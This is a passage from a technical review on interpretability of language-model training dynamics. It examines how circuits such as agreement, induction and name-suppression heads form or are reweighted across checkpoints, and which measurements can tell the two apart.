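$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the gap after replacing the components' activity with its average. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after replacing it with their activity on the partner sentence, where the subject has the other number. $G'$ is the gap when the model runs on the partner sentence with nothing replaced, still counted in favour of the original verb. High necessity means the model loses its preference without these components. High sufficiency means changing only these components shifts the gap almost as much as changing the subject's number does.

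In the finished Pythia-1B, $G$ is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Yao's team put together a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging out its activity reduced $G$ to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. Swapping in the activity from the partner sentence moved $G$ to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the partner sentence itself, so the circuit's sufficiency is 83%.

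Before building this circuit, they had tracked agreement through training. At each checkpoint they ranked all the neurons at the subject by estimated contribution and counted how many of the top neurons were needed to reach 50% on both measures. The table shows this count for Pythia-1B, along with the scores of the three heads that carried most of the information to the verb. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, and L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

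| Step | Neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the neurons that stayed important had been important from the start. Of the 83 important neurons at step 5,000, 70 were among the earlier 555, and 18 of the 21 at step 18,000 were still in the final set. So at the subject, training mainly reweighted existing neurons and concentrated the effect in a few of them.

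The count includes only the neurons that account for half of the effect, and the others may still contribute. It also covers only the subject's position. When Yao and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, the count for Pythia-1B rose again at the end of training, probably because the model had come to rely more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb.

### One head takes over from two

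After step 2,000, a new mechanism formed and the old one lost most of its influence, so the heads show replacement rather than reweighting. L13H7 did almost nothing for agreement at step 2,000 but was by far the most important head by the end. Over the same period, L15H7 lost nearly all its influence and L15H2 kept about half. The total gap hardly changed, from 3.21 to 3.48, so the falling percentages reflect a real loss of influence.

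The replacement was also slow. L13H7 passed 10% of its final score after step 2,000, half of it before step 18,000, and 90% only after step 50,000. If the score rose steadily between checkpoints, the change took at least 45,000 steps, or almost a third of the run, and its relative width was at least 2.5. The model's accuracy at steps 2,000 and 143,000 does not show any of this change.

Yao's team blocked each head in turn to see which one each important neuron was acting through. Early in training most acted through L15H7, later many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13H7. Because all later layers read the same running total, L13H7 could start using the output of neurons in earlier layers without any change in those neurons.

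Most of this change is reassignment, since one head replaced another in the same role. But the algorithm also changed a little. The heads in layer 15 took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself, whereas L13H7 increasingly took it from the preposition as well. Swapping only what L13H7 read at the subject gave a sufficiency of 38%, and swapping only what it read at the preposition gave 18%. Layer 15 is the model's last, so little or no processing can follow a head there. Eight of the 18 neurons in the small circuit come after L13H7, and some of them raise the right verb's score while others lower it.

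### Ten runs and two setbacks

In the smaller models, the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten runs, and the set of top three heads changed in all ten. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of the six runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one, so the changes had no common direction.

The number of neurons fell more consistently. In the eight runs that trained without serious trouble, the median count dropped from about 470 at step 2,000 to 14 at the end. When Yao and colleagues compared the sets at steps 50,000 and 143,000, nearly all the neurons in the smaller set were also in the larger one.

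The other two runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in training loss around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their neuron counts jumped at the same time. Seed 3 needed 12 leading neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end. The two sets shared no neurons, but the model's agreement accuracy didn't suffer. Seed 4 went from 35 neurons to 255, and only one of the original 35 remained. It lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it, and training ended before the circuit had become sparse again.

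In these two runs, the circuit that shrank from 41 neurons to 31 kept doing the same job with mostly the same neurons, but the one that grew from 12 to 30 did not. You couldn't tell this from the neuron counts alone. Seed 3's circuit also shrank again after its setback, which suggests that whatever makes the circuits sparse continues to act late in training.

Yao's team suspect that the early, diffuse circuit is a scaffold for the later one, but they haven't tested this. They also compare the change to grokking, where a sparse general circuit replaces memorised answers. The comparison is loose, because the early agreement circuit already works on thousands of possible combinations of nouns and prepositions, most of which the model has probably never seen.

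### Induction heads that come and go

Induction heads form early in training, and models keep their ability to continue repeated text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) asks whether the same heads provide this ability throughout. It compares up to ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. In each test sequence of random tokens, a pair AB appears once and A appears again later. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position.

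Xu compared the early heads with the final ones in two ways. The first was to check when each head in the finished circuit had appeared. By this measure, two-thirds of the circuit was present after about 2% of training in Pythia, 0.3% in OLMo and 0.8% in OLMoE. The finished circuits have only three or four heads, so each figure is based on two or three heads.

The second was to take all the heads that passed the test when the circuit first appeared, whether or not they lasted. Xu compared this early set $A$ with the final set $B$ by their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

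$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu replaced the threshold of 50 with values between 30 and 100.

An overlap of a third can arise in different ways. If the early and final circuits each have four heads and share two, the overlap is 2/6, even though half of the early circuit has survived. The overlap is also a third if a single early head stays and two others join it, but then no head has been lost. OLMo is an example of the second case, since heads joined its circuit and none dropped out. Only Pythia and OLMoE lost strong heads. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to an average position, but by the end these figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

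Which heads count as induction heads also depends on the threshold. In the finished Pythia model, 33 heads had induction selectivity so high that random targets would almost never produce it, but only a few passed the threshold of 50. Some of the turnover may therefore be heads changing rank within a larger group of weak induction heads. This can't explain every case, because OLMo's L12H8 went from no preference for the right token to attending to it 56 times as strongly.

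### What becomes of a former induction head

A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still help the model continue repeated text. To test this, Xu set the outputs of such heads to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads in the same layers. The result varied with the kind of head they had become.

Some of these heads had become attention sinks, which send most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. In Pythia, three of these heads became sinks. Removing them when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no meaningful difference. OLMoE had one such head, and removing it had no clear effect either. Over training, the number of sinks rose suddenly in OLMo and gradually in the other two models, and no sink turned back into another kind of head.

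Others, including OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads, had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. Removing one of those two, L6H1, from the finished model still lowered the model's score by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads did. Another OLMoE head had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and had never shown the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points.

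According to Xu, finding the earlier occurrence is the first step of induction, so a head that becomes a duplicate-token head has moved to another role within the same circuit. But the two-head circuit that Olsson and colleagues described has no separate step for this, because its induction head attends directly to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Duplicate-token heads may therefore belong to a second way of computing the same answer. The ablations show that these heads matter but not which explanation is correct, so L6H1 may have changed roles within the same circuit or become part of a new algorithm.

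The evidence for the two fates comes from very few heads, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. Xu had one training run per model, so the difference between OLMoE and the others could be chance. The test uses random tokens, and the finished models predict the right one only about 4–5% of the time, so a loss of 3 percentage points is most of their accuracy. Removing heads from the early checkpoints lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, so accuracy there must have been at least 10%. Behaviour on this test was therefore less stable than the word "turnover" might suggest, and the losses at different checkpoints aren't directly comparable.

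### From copying a token to representing a task

Some induction heads develop a more abstract function. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt gives ten words with their opposites and then an eleventh word, an induction head can only copy from the prompt, which may not contain the right answer. A function-vector head passes on a signal that amounts to "give the opposite".

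To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then took other prompts, shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average. A head has a high function-vector score if inserting its average raises the model's score for the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores climbed gradually until the end of training. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores grew, but no head changed in the other direction.

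They suggest that induction is a stepping stone towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. The fact that heads change only from induction to function-vector is only weak support for this, because induction heads appear so much earlier that most changes would go this way anyway. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so this step can't be necessary for every head.

Yin and Steinhardt consider a rival account in which these heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They point out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm, which is hard to explain if the important heads have to combine both mechanisms. But that argument concerns function-vector heads in general, not specifically the heads that changed. For those heads, the induction score measures only where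 a head attends on repeated random tokens, and OLMoE's duplicate-token heads show that a head can lose this pattern and still contribute.

Ablations in the finished models show which ability each kind of head supports. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy on tasks like the opposites, while removing induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads hurt it no more than removing random heads. Induction heads still mattered more for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens of a text, although the difference between the two kinds of head shrank in larger models.

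This is the best candidate for a new algorithm, since representing a task is a different computation from copying a token. It is weaker evidence for replacement, because the model's behaviour changed too. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads, and kept rising. The ablations were done on finished models, so they don't show whether induction heads caused that first improvement. Removing induction heads at the early checkpoints would test this.

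### Copying before suppression

Early in training, Pythia models do score "Tom" above "Anna" in sentences like the one about the bakery. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave models such sentences and checked which of the two names had the higher score. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and then rose to almost 100%. At the lowest point, the model gave the wrong name an average probability of about 2.4% and the right one about 1.2%, so neither was a likely completion. The larger models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, showed the same dip. Nine further runs of the smallest model did too, with accuracy falling to 27.7% on average.

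The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period. A researcher who looked only at the loss, or only at the final checkpoint, would have no reason to suspect that the model had ever preferred the wrong name.

Dahiya and Blondin found a group of heads that made the dip worse at its lowest point. They replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised the score of "Anna" relative to "Tom" by 0.80, enough to turn an average lead of 0.75 for "Tom" into about a tie. In the two larger models, the score rose less, by 0.29 and 0.38. When they changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention of "Tom", the heads began to favour the new name, so the heads seem to copy a name forward.

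The finished model relies heavily on a different head, which attends to the second "Tom" and lowers that name's score. This head gave the second "Tom" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. If nothing unusual happened in between, the attention pattern formed within 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. The head's influence grew more slowly. At step 3,000, it lowered the score of "Tom" by only about a fifth as much as it would at the end.

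To test whether this head could have prevented the dip, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The model then chose the right name in 69% of sentences instead of 32%. The transplant closed 35% of the gap to the finished model, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. In the larger models it closed 68% and 41%.

This is much better evidence that a new mechanism formed than a rise in accuracy would be. The early model could already use the suppressing head's output, at least in part, but the head wasn't yet producing it. The rescue was incomplete, so other parts of the circuit must also have developed later. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once something has raised the wrong name's score, or the training data may favour this order.

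### Contributions that change sign

The old mechanism may still favour "Tom" in the finished model. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160-million-parameter model's internal state at the first "Tom" with random numbers of the same overall size, the score of "Anna" relative to "Tom" rose by 2.15 at the lowest point of the dip. It rose by 2.08 in the finished model, so information from the first mention still favoured the wrong name about as much as before. This is consistent with later components outweighing a copying mechanism that is still active. The result is inconclusive because the replacement erases everything the model has stored at that word, not just what the copying heads use.

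The same replacement at the second "Tom" had a quite different effect. It shifted the output toward "Anna" by 0.92 in the early model and away from "Anna" by 4.13 in the finished one, so the state at that position had gone from harmful to useful. This is probably because the suppressing head uses this position to select which name to lower, and it hardly did so at step 2,000. A component's contribution can therefore change sign when a downstream component starts to use it, even if the component that produces it stays the same.

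Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters showed the same reversal when the state at the second mention was replaced with the state from a matching sentence without the repetition. OLMo 1B did too, although the early benefit was only 0.04. In the task about years, replacing the state at the starting year's last two digits helped slightly at step 1,000 but did great harm at the end of training. These checks establish that reversals are common in such tasks, but not that copying and suppression cause them all.

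Some measures of a component's influence can miss a reversal in its effect. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* follows a circuit for matching nested brackets through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Three heads in layer 7 and two in later layers read which type of bracket has to close next. The paper mainly measures a component's effect by how far the model's predictions move when the component's output is set to zero, a distance that is never negative. If a head first favoured the wrong bracket and later the right one, its measured effect would fall to zero and rise again, and a researcher with widely spaced checkpoints might see no change. Measuring the change in the right bracket's score relative to a wrong one's would reveal the reversal, because that change can be positive or negative.

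## Which measurements can separate the two readings

To tell whether a mechanism formed or training reweighted existing ones, researchers have to look inside the network and usually change part of it. Closely spaced checkpoints and well-chosen scores can show how fast the network changed, but they can't distinguish the two processes because either can be fast or slow.

### A jump between two checkpoints

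The sharpest change Xu found in OLMo 1B was the spread of attention sinks. A head counted as a sink if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as strongly as to an average position.

| Tokens seen | Heads that were sinks (of 256) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 0 | 0% |
| 117 billion | 19 | 7.4% |
| 264 billion | 180 | 70.3% |
| 1,350 billion | 207 | 80.9% |

Xu calls the rise between 117 and 264 billion tokens a "sharp phase transition". A sudden step would fit these figures, with 161 heads becoming sinks at one moment between the two checkpoints. So would a smooth curve. If $x$ is the number of tokens in billions, the curve

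$$s(x)=\frac{80.9\%}{1+(182.8/x)^{5.15}}$$

gives 0.1% at 52 billion tokens and matches the other three percentages. It rises from 10% to 90% of its total change between about 119 and 280 billion tokens. That is 5% of the run, with a relative width of 0.88.

This curve is a calculation from the published percentages and doesn't appear in the paper. It has three adjustable numbers, so it would almost certainly match three points. Its only real test is at 52 billion tokens, where it predicts a third of one head and the table shows none. Elsewhere the paper dates the first sink to 10 billion tokens, but a single head would barely affect the fit. The curve therefore shows only that a smooth rise is possible.

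One more checkpoint, at about 183 billion tokens, would help a lot in separating the two readings. About 40% of heads would be sinks there if the change follows the smooth curve, but a single step would put the share at about 7% or about 70%, depending on which side of the step the checkpoint falls. Xu acknowledges that a finer grid might make the change look sharper or smoother.

The same data do support the weaker claim that sinks spread over a relatively narrower stretch of training in OLMo than in Pythia 1B. In Pythia, their share was 10.9% at 6 billion tokens, about 30% at 21 billion, 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at the end. If the share never fell between checkpoints, the relative width of its rise was at least 3.5, which is about four times that of the smooth curve for OLMo.

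The choice of axis can exaggerate or hide a jump. The smooth rise in OLMo takes up 5% of a linear axis, but 12% of a logarithmic axis from 2 to 3,048 billion tokens. The logarithmic axis compresses late changes, so a change from 2,500 to 2,900 billion tokens takes up 13% of the linear axis but only 2% of the logarithmic one. Even a quantity that grows at a constant rate throughout the run appears to rise suddenly on the logarithmic axis, because it stays below 10% of its final value for the first 69% of the plot.

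Researchers with closely spaced checkpoints can test how much their conclusions depend on the spacing by leaving some out and repeating the analysis. Adolph and colleagues did this with observations of infants, and Carroll and colleagues did it with transformer checkpoints. If the checkpoints are too far apart, POLCA or the local learning coefficient may help researchers decide where to look more closely, but neither identifies the mechanism that changed.

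### Scores that create jumps

Counting sinks can also make a gradual change look abrupt. A head's attention to the first token could grow smoothly from 20 to 40 times the average, and the head would still switch from "not a sink" to "sink" at 30. The same problem started a long dispute about language models' abilities.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews this dispute, which began with a list of 137 abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps come from scores like accuracy, which give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with the same probability, then raising that probability from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer's team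 counted wrong tokens instead, GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

The same effect occurs within a training run. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication, with up to 256 checkpoints per run. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. When the log-probability passed its midpoint, accuracy was typically still between 0% and 15%.

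Berti and colleagues criticize Schaeffer's argument. They point out that if a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth plots has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to almost 100% looks small. The first objection matters more for judging whether the model can add than for working out how the mechanism developed, since a circuit that handles three digits out of four is progress towards one that handles all four.

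A better reply is to use a continuous score and check whether any sudden change remains. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters with checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On an English and a Chinese multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold.

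The Brier score did too. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. Above the loss threshold, the models' scores improved but were still no better than 0.75.

Du and colleagues conclude that continuous scores don't remove the tipping point. After that point, however, performance climbs gradually as the loss falls, so the scores show a late start rather than a jump. A late start is also compatible with steady progress inside the network. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to know the answer and match it to the right letter. Until it can do the matching, its knowledge can grow for a long time without affecting any score of its output.

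The later work that Berti and colleagues review supports neither side completely. In one study, researchers mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds in both model size and the share of biographies, even when they measured validation loss, which is continuous. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. They require evidence of a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities remain untested against it.

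### What an average over seeds hides

In a 2026 study that Berti and colleagues also describe, Zhao and colleagues trained 200–250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition, using different seeds. Near the size at which the ability seemed to appear, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on which group each run fell into.

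Zhao's team also retrained parts of two Qwen language models with 80 seeds. When they measured performance on exam questions with a continuous loss instead of accuracy, the results still formed more than one group, so the split between runs isn't just an effect of scoring by accuracy.

These experiments compared finished networks of different sizes, but differences between seeds cause a similar problem when researchers average learning curves. Suppose that ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy in a single step, the first at step 10,000, the next at 11,000, and so on up to 19,000. Their mean accuracy rises gradually from 10% at step 10,000 to 90% at step 18,000, even though every run improved in one step. Ten runs that all improved steadily from step 9,000 to step 19,000 would give almost the same mean. The median rises from 0% to 100% between steps 14,000 and 15,000, which is far more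 abrupt than the mean but still slower than any single run.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring the width in each run and then averaging the widths. They could also line up the runs at their midpoints and average the curves. Lining them up at their steepest points is riskier, because the steepest point in a noisy curve may be a chance fluctuation, and averaging curves aligned on such fluctuations produces a false jump.

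The problem is worse when the pooled models differ in more than their seeds. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang looked at more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The models differed in architecture and training data, so even if every model family had a jump, the jumps could have come at different model sizes and blurred together.

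### Searching again at every checkpoint

To find out which mechanism changed, researchers often use backward tracking, in which they start with the finished circuit and measure its components at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses are examples, because both use key frequencies taken from the finished network.

Backward tracking can make a stable ability look as if it is still forming. Suppose that heads A and B each add 2 to the score of "Anna" early in training. By the end, A adds nothing, while B and a new head, C, each add 2. The three ways of following this circuit give different results:

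| Heads measured | Early contribution | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Final circuit (B and C) | 2 | 4 |
| Early circuit (A and B) | 4 | 2 |
| Circuit found again at each checkpoint | 4 | 4 |

Only a fresh search at each checkpoint shows that one head replaced another while the total stayed the same. Xu found this kind of turnover in induction circuits, where tracking the final heads backwards would have missed the strong early heads that later dropped out.

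A fresh search needs a threshold that is equally strict throughout training. To check this in Pythia 1B, Xu measured attention to random positions instead of the correct ones at five checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end. The 99th percentile of selectivity in these random measurements stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1, so a fixed threshold is reasonable. The highest random value varied from 7 to 768, so it would be a poor basis for a threshold.

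Searching repeatedly also increases the risk of picking components that scored well by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by finding the circuit with one set of prompts and measuring its influence with another. But they will still miss components that don't match what they are searching for, such as the duplicate-token heads that helped OLMoE continue repeated text.

### Backup components and shares of influence

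Ablation can also make a component appear to have lost influence when its contribution has not changed. Suppose one head adds 3 to the margin between "Anna" and "Tom". Early in training, ablating it lowers the margin by 3. Later, a backup head develops that adds nothing while the main head is active but adds 2 when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head now lowers the margin by only 1. Its measured influence has fallen by two-thirds, although it still contributes 3 in the intact network.

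The network has only gained a backup here, but a series of single ablations would look like reweighting or replacement. Researchers could tell the difference by ablating both heads together, which lowers the margin by 3. But OLMo 1B has 256 heads, which makes 32,640 possible pairs, and a backup may involve more than one head. Comparing the effect of ablating a head with its direct contribution to the score takes less compute. If the direct contribution stays the same while the effect of ablation shrinks, a backup is a likely explanation. Holding later components' activity fixed during the ablation also stops those components from compensating, but misses any of the head's influence that passes through them.

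Researchers also need both the size of a mechanism's effect and its share of the total to tell whether it faded during training. If a mechanism contributes 2 points of a 4-point margin early in training and 2 points of a 10-point margin at the end, its share falls from 50% to 20%, but its effect stays the same size. The falling share does reflect reweighting, since the mechanism's relative influence has changed, but it doesn't show that the mechanism faded.

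### Is the feature new?

A crosscoder can help to show whether the network already had a piece of information at an earlier checkpoint. It is a separate network that researchers train to describe a layer's activity at several checkpoints with one shared list of features, such as "plural noun". For checkpoint $t$ and input $x$, it approximates the activity as

$$\hat a_t(x)=b_t+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{i,t}.$$

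Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the input $x$, and its value is the same for all checkpoints. The vector $d_{i,t}$ gives the feature's direction and strength at checkpoint $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. Training the crosscoder penalises long vectors for active features, so a feature's vector shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. A vector that starts near zero and grows suggests that a feature formed. If the vector was already long at the early checkpoint and only the feature's effect on the output grew, reweighting is more likely.

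Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Some features, mainly responses to particular tokens, were already present in the untrained networks. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, so neither reading describes all features.

Crosscoder features don't always appear at the same time as the related attention heads. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia models at around step 1,000. Both measurements may be right, because the crosscoder measured the activity of one middle layer, and a head can move information before that layer has many distinct features for it.

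It can also be unclear whether two checkpoints have the same feature. Most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. The crosscoder counts the earlier and later versions as one feature because they respond to the same inputs, but a later component that reads the old direction would no longer detect it. The opposite error is also possible. If a feature gradually starts to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder may represent it as one feature fading and another forming.

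The choice of checkpoints can also distort crosscoder results. Ge and colleagues measured a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which it was strong. Of their 32 checkpoints, 20 came before step 10,000. A feature present from step 14,000 to the end would have a measured lifetime of 12 checkpoints, or 38% of the total, although it existed for 90% of the training steps. More checkpoints would help, but the memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to their number.

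Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, combined crosscoders with estimates of each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement. They compared three checkpoints at a time in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. If $E_{i,t}$ is the estimated effect of removing feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,t}=\frac{|E_{i,t}|}{\sum_{u}|E_{i,u}|}.$$

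In Pythia, agreement accuracy was roughly stable between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but the important features kept changing. A feature for plural nouns for people was most important at 4 billion tokens, while one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. Early features were often more specific, such as one that responded to the word fragment "-ans".

The measure shows when a feature matters most, but not how large its effect is. Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give the same three shares as effects of 1, 1 and 8. The measure also uses absolute values, so it can't show when a feature's effect changes sign. Three checkpoints provide very little information about speed, since the preposition feature could have gained its influence at any time in a stretch of 282 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and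 that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee a causal effect.

### Early signs that may not be early parts

Probes can sometimes decode an answer from a network that can't yet produce it. In the small transformers that Billa trained, simple classifiers could decode the correct next token from the last layer's activity at checkpoints where the model still failed the task. The network may have had no mechanism that used this information, so its later success could still have required a new mechanism.

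A quantity that changes before behaviour does can be even less specific. Billa measured how many dimensions the networks' activity effectively used. This number dropped within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task, then recovered. On hard tasks, the drop always came before the network learned the task. But "hard" meant that learning took thousands of steps, so the drop could hardly have come later.

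Xu reports a similar early sign for single heads. In Pythia 1B, the outputs of the strongest induction head became about ten times more varied between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training, but the head didn't pass the threshold for induction until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. Other kinds of head, including sinks, also had varied outputs, so the sign can suggest which heads to examine, but not what they will do.

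### Moving activity between checkpoints

A more direct test is to run two checkpoints on the same sentence and copy one head's activity from the later network into the earlier one. If the early network then answers correctly, the rest of it could already use the head's output. Copying in the other direction tests whether the early head's output would be good enough for the later network. Together, the two tests have four possible results:

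| Late activity in the early network | Early activity in the late network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Fails | The head formed later, and the components that read it were ready |
| Doesn't help | Works | The head was ready, and the components that read it changed |
| Helps | Works | The head already worked, and training made it stronger |
| Doesn't help | Fails | Both parts changed, or the two networks use different directions |

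Scaling the early head's activity makes the test more precise. If that activity works in the late network only after being multiplied by a constant, the early head was already computing the right signal but too weakly, which suggests reweighting.

Dahiya and Blondin's transplant of the suppressing head is close to the test in the table's first column, but they copied the head's weights instead of its activity. The transplanted head therefore still depended on inputs from the early network. Copied activity doesn't depend on those inputs, so doing both would show whether the inputs the head needs were also missing. The comparison could also help explain why the transplant closed only about a third of the gap in the smallest model.

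The problem in the table's last row is serious for early checkpoints, because the directions of features change sharply at around step 1,000. A head's activity could carry the right information in a direction that the other network doesn't use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* by learning a translation between checkpoints. They used information from an earlier checkpoint to rebuild the final network's activity, inserted the result into the final network, and measured how its predictions changed.

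Across seven language models, this typically lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. But the rebuilt activity was no closer to the original than the average activity would have been. Much of a layer's activity evidently has little effect on the predictions tested, so a small drop in accuracy isn't enough to show that the early network contained the right mechanism. Inserting the average activity as a control would show how much the early checkpoint had contributed. Like a probe, the translation can also extract information that the early network never used.

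### Changing the course of training

Comparing checkpoints can show what changed but not what the change depended on. To learn that, researchers have to restart training with something altered. For instance, clamping experiments showed that the parts of an induction circuit develop smoothly when the other parts are already in place.

Freezing weights can help separate formation from reweighting. Researchers could restart a run from an early checkpoint, freeze the weights of the suspected mechanism and train everything else, including one number that scales the mechanism's output. If the later change still happens and depends on the frozen mechanism, then that mechanism already worked and only its influence had to grow. If the change doesn't happen, the mechanism probably still had to form. Researchers need to ablate the mechanism at the end to test whether the change depends on it, because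 a network can develop the same ability in another way. When Singh and colleagues removed three important heads, for example, in-context learning developed without them.

Freezing part of a network rules out only explanations that depend on that part. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned language models on ten sentences where the right word had a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". They measured the right word's lead over its rival after every training step, so no gap between checkpoints could create a jump. The lead still jumped in some sentences. It also jumped when they froze the embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) and trained only small additions to the network.

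They conclude that the jumps come entirely from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Freezing the embeddings does rule out a sudden change in them, but the additions could still rapidly change what the layers compute. Plotting the difference between the two words' scores before the softmax would help. If that difference grows steadily while the lead in probability jumps, the softmax is responsible.

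The table lists what each measurement should show if a mechanism formed between two checkpoints and if training only changed its influence.

| Measurement | Formation predicts | Reweighting predicts | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| More checkpoints | A fast or slow change | A fast or slow change | A wide gap makes a slow change look like a jump |
| Continuous score | A fast or slow change | A fast or slow change | The output stays flat while a part develops |
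| Many seeds | Fast or slow changes, at times that may differ | Fast or slow changes, at times that may differ | The mean blurs jumps that happen at different times |
| Backward tracking | The final circuit has almost no effect early on | The final circuit already has some effect | It misses components that later drop out |
| Fresh search with ablation | The search finds the mechanism only at the later checkpoint | The search finds it at both, with different influence | Backup components hide the effect of removing it |
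| Crosscoder | The feature's vector is near zero early on | The vector is already long, but its effect changes | A feature that changes gradually looks like two features |
| Late activity in the early network | The answer improves if later components are ready | The answer improves only if the early activity was too weak | The two networks may use different directions |
| Early activity in the late network | It fails even when scaled up | It works, perhaps after scaling up | The two networks may use different directions |
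| Freezing the early mechanism and resuming training | The change fails or takes another route | The change still happens through the frozen mechanism | Another mechanism may produce the same behaviour |
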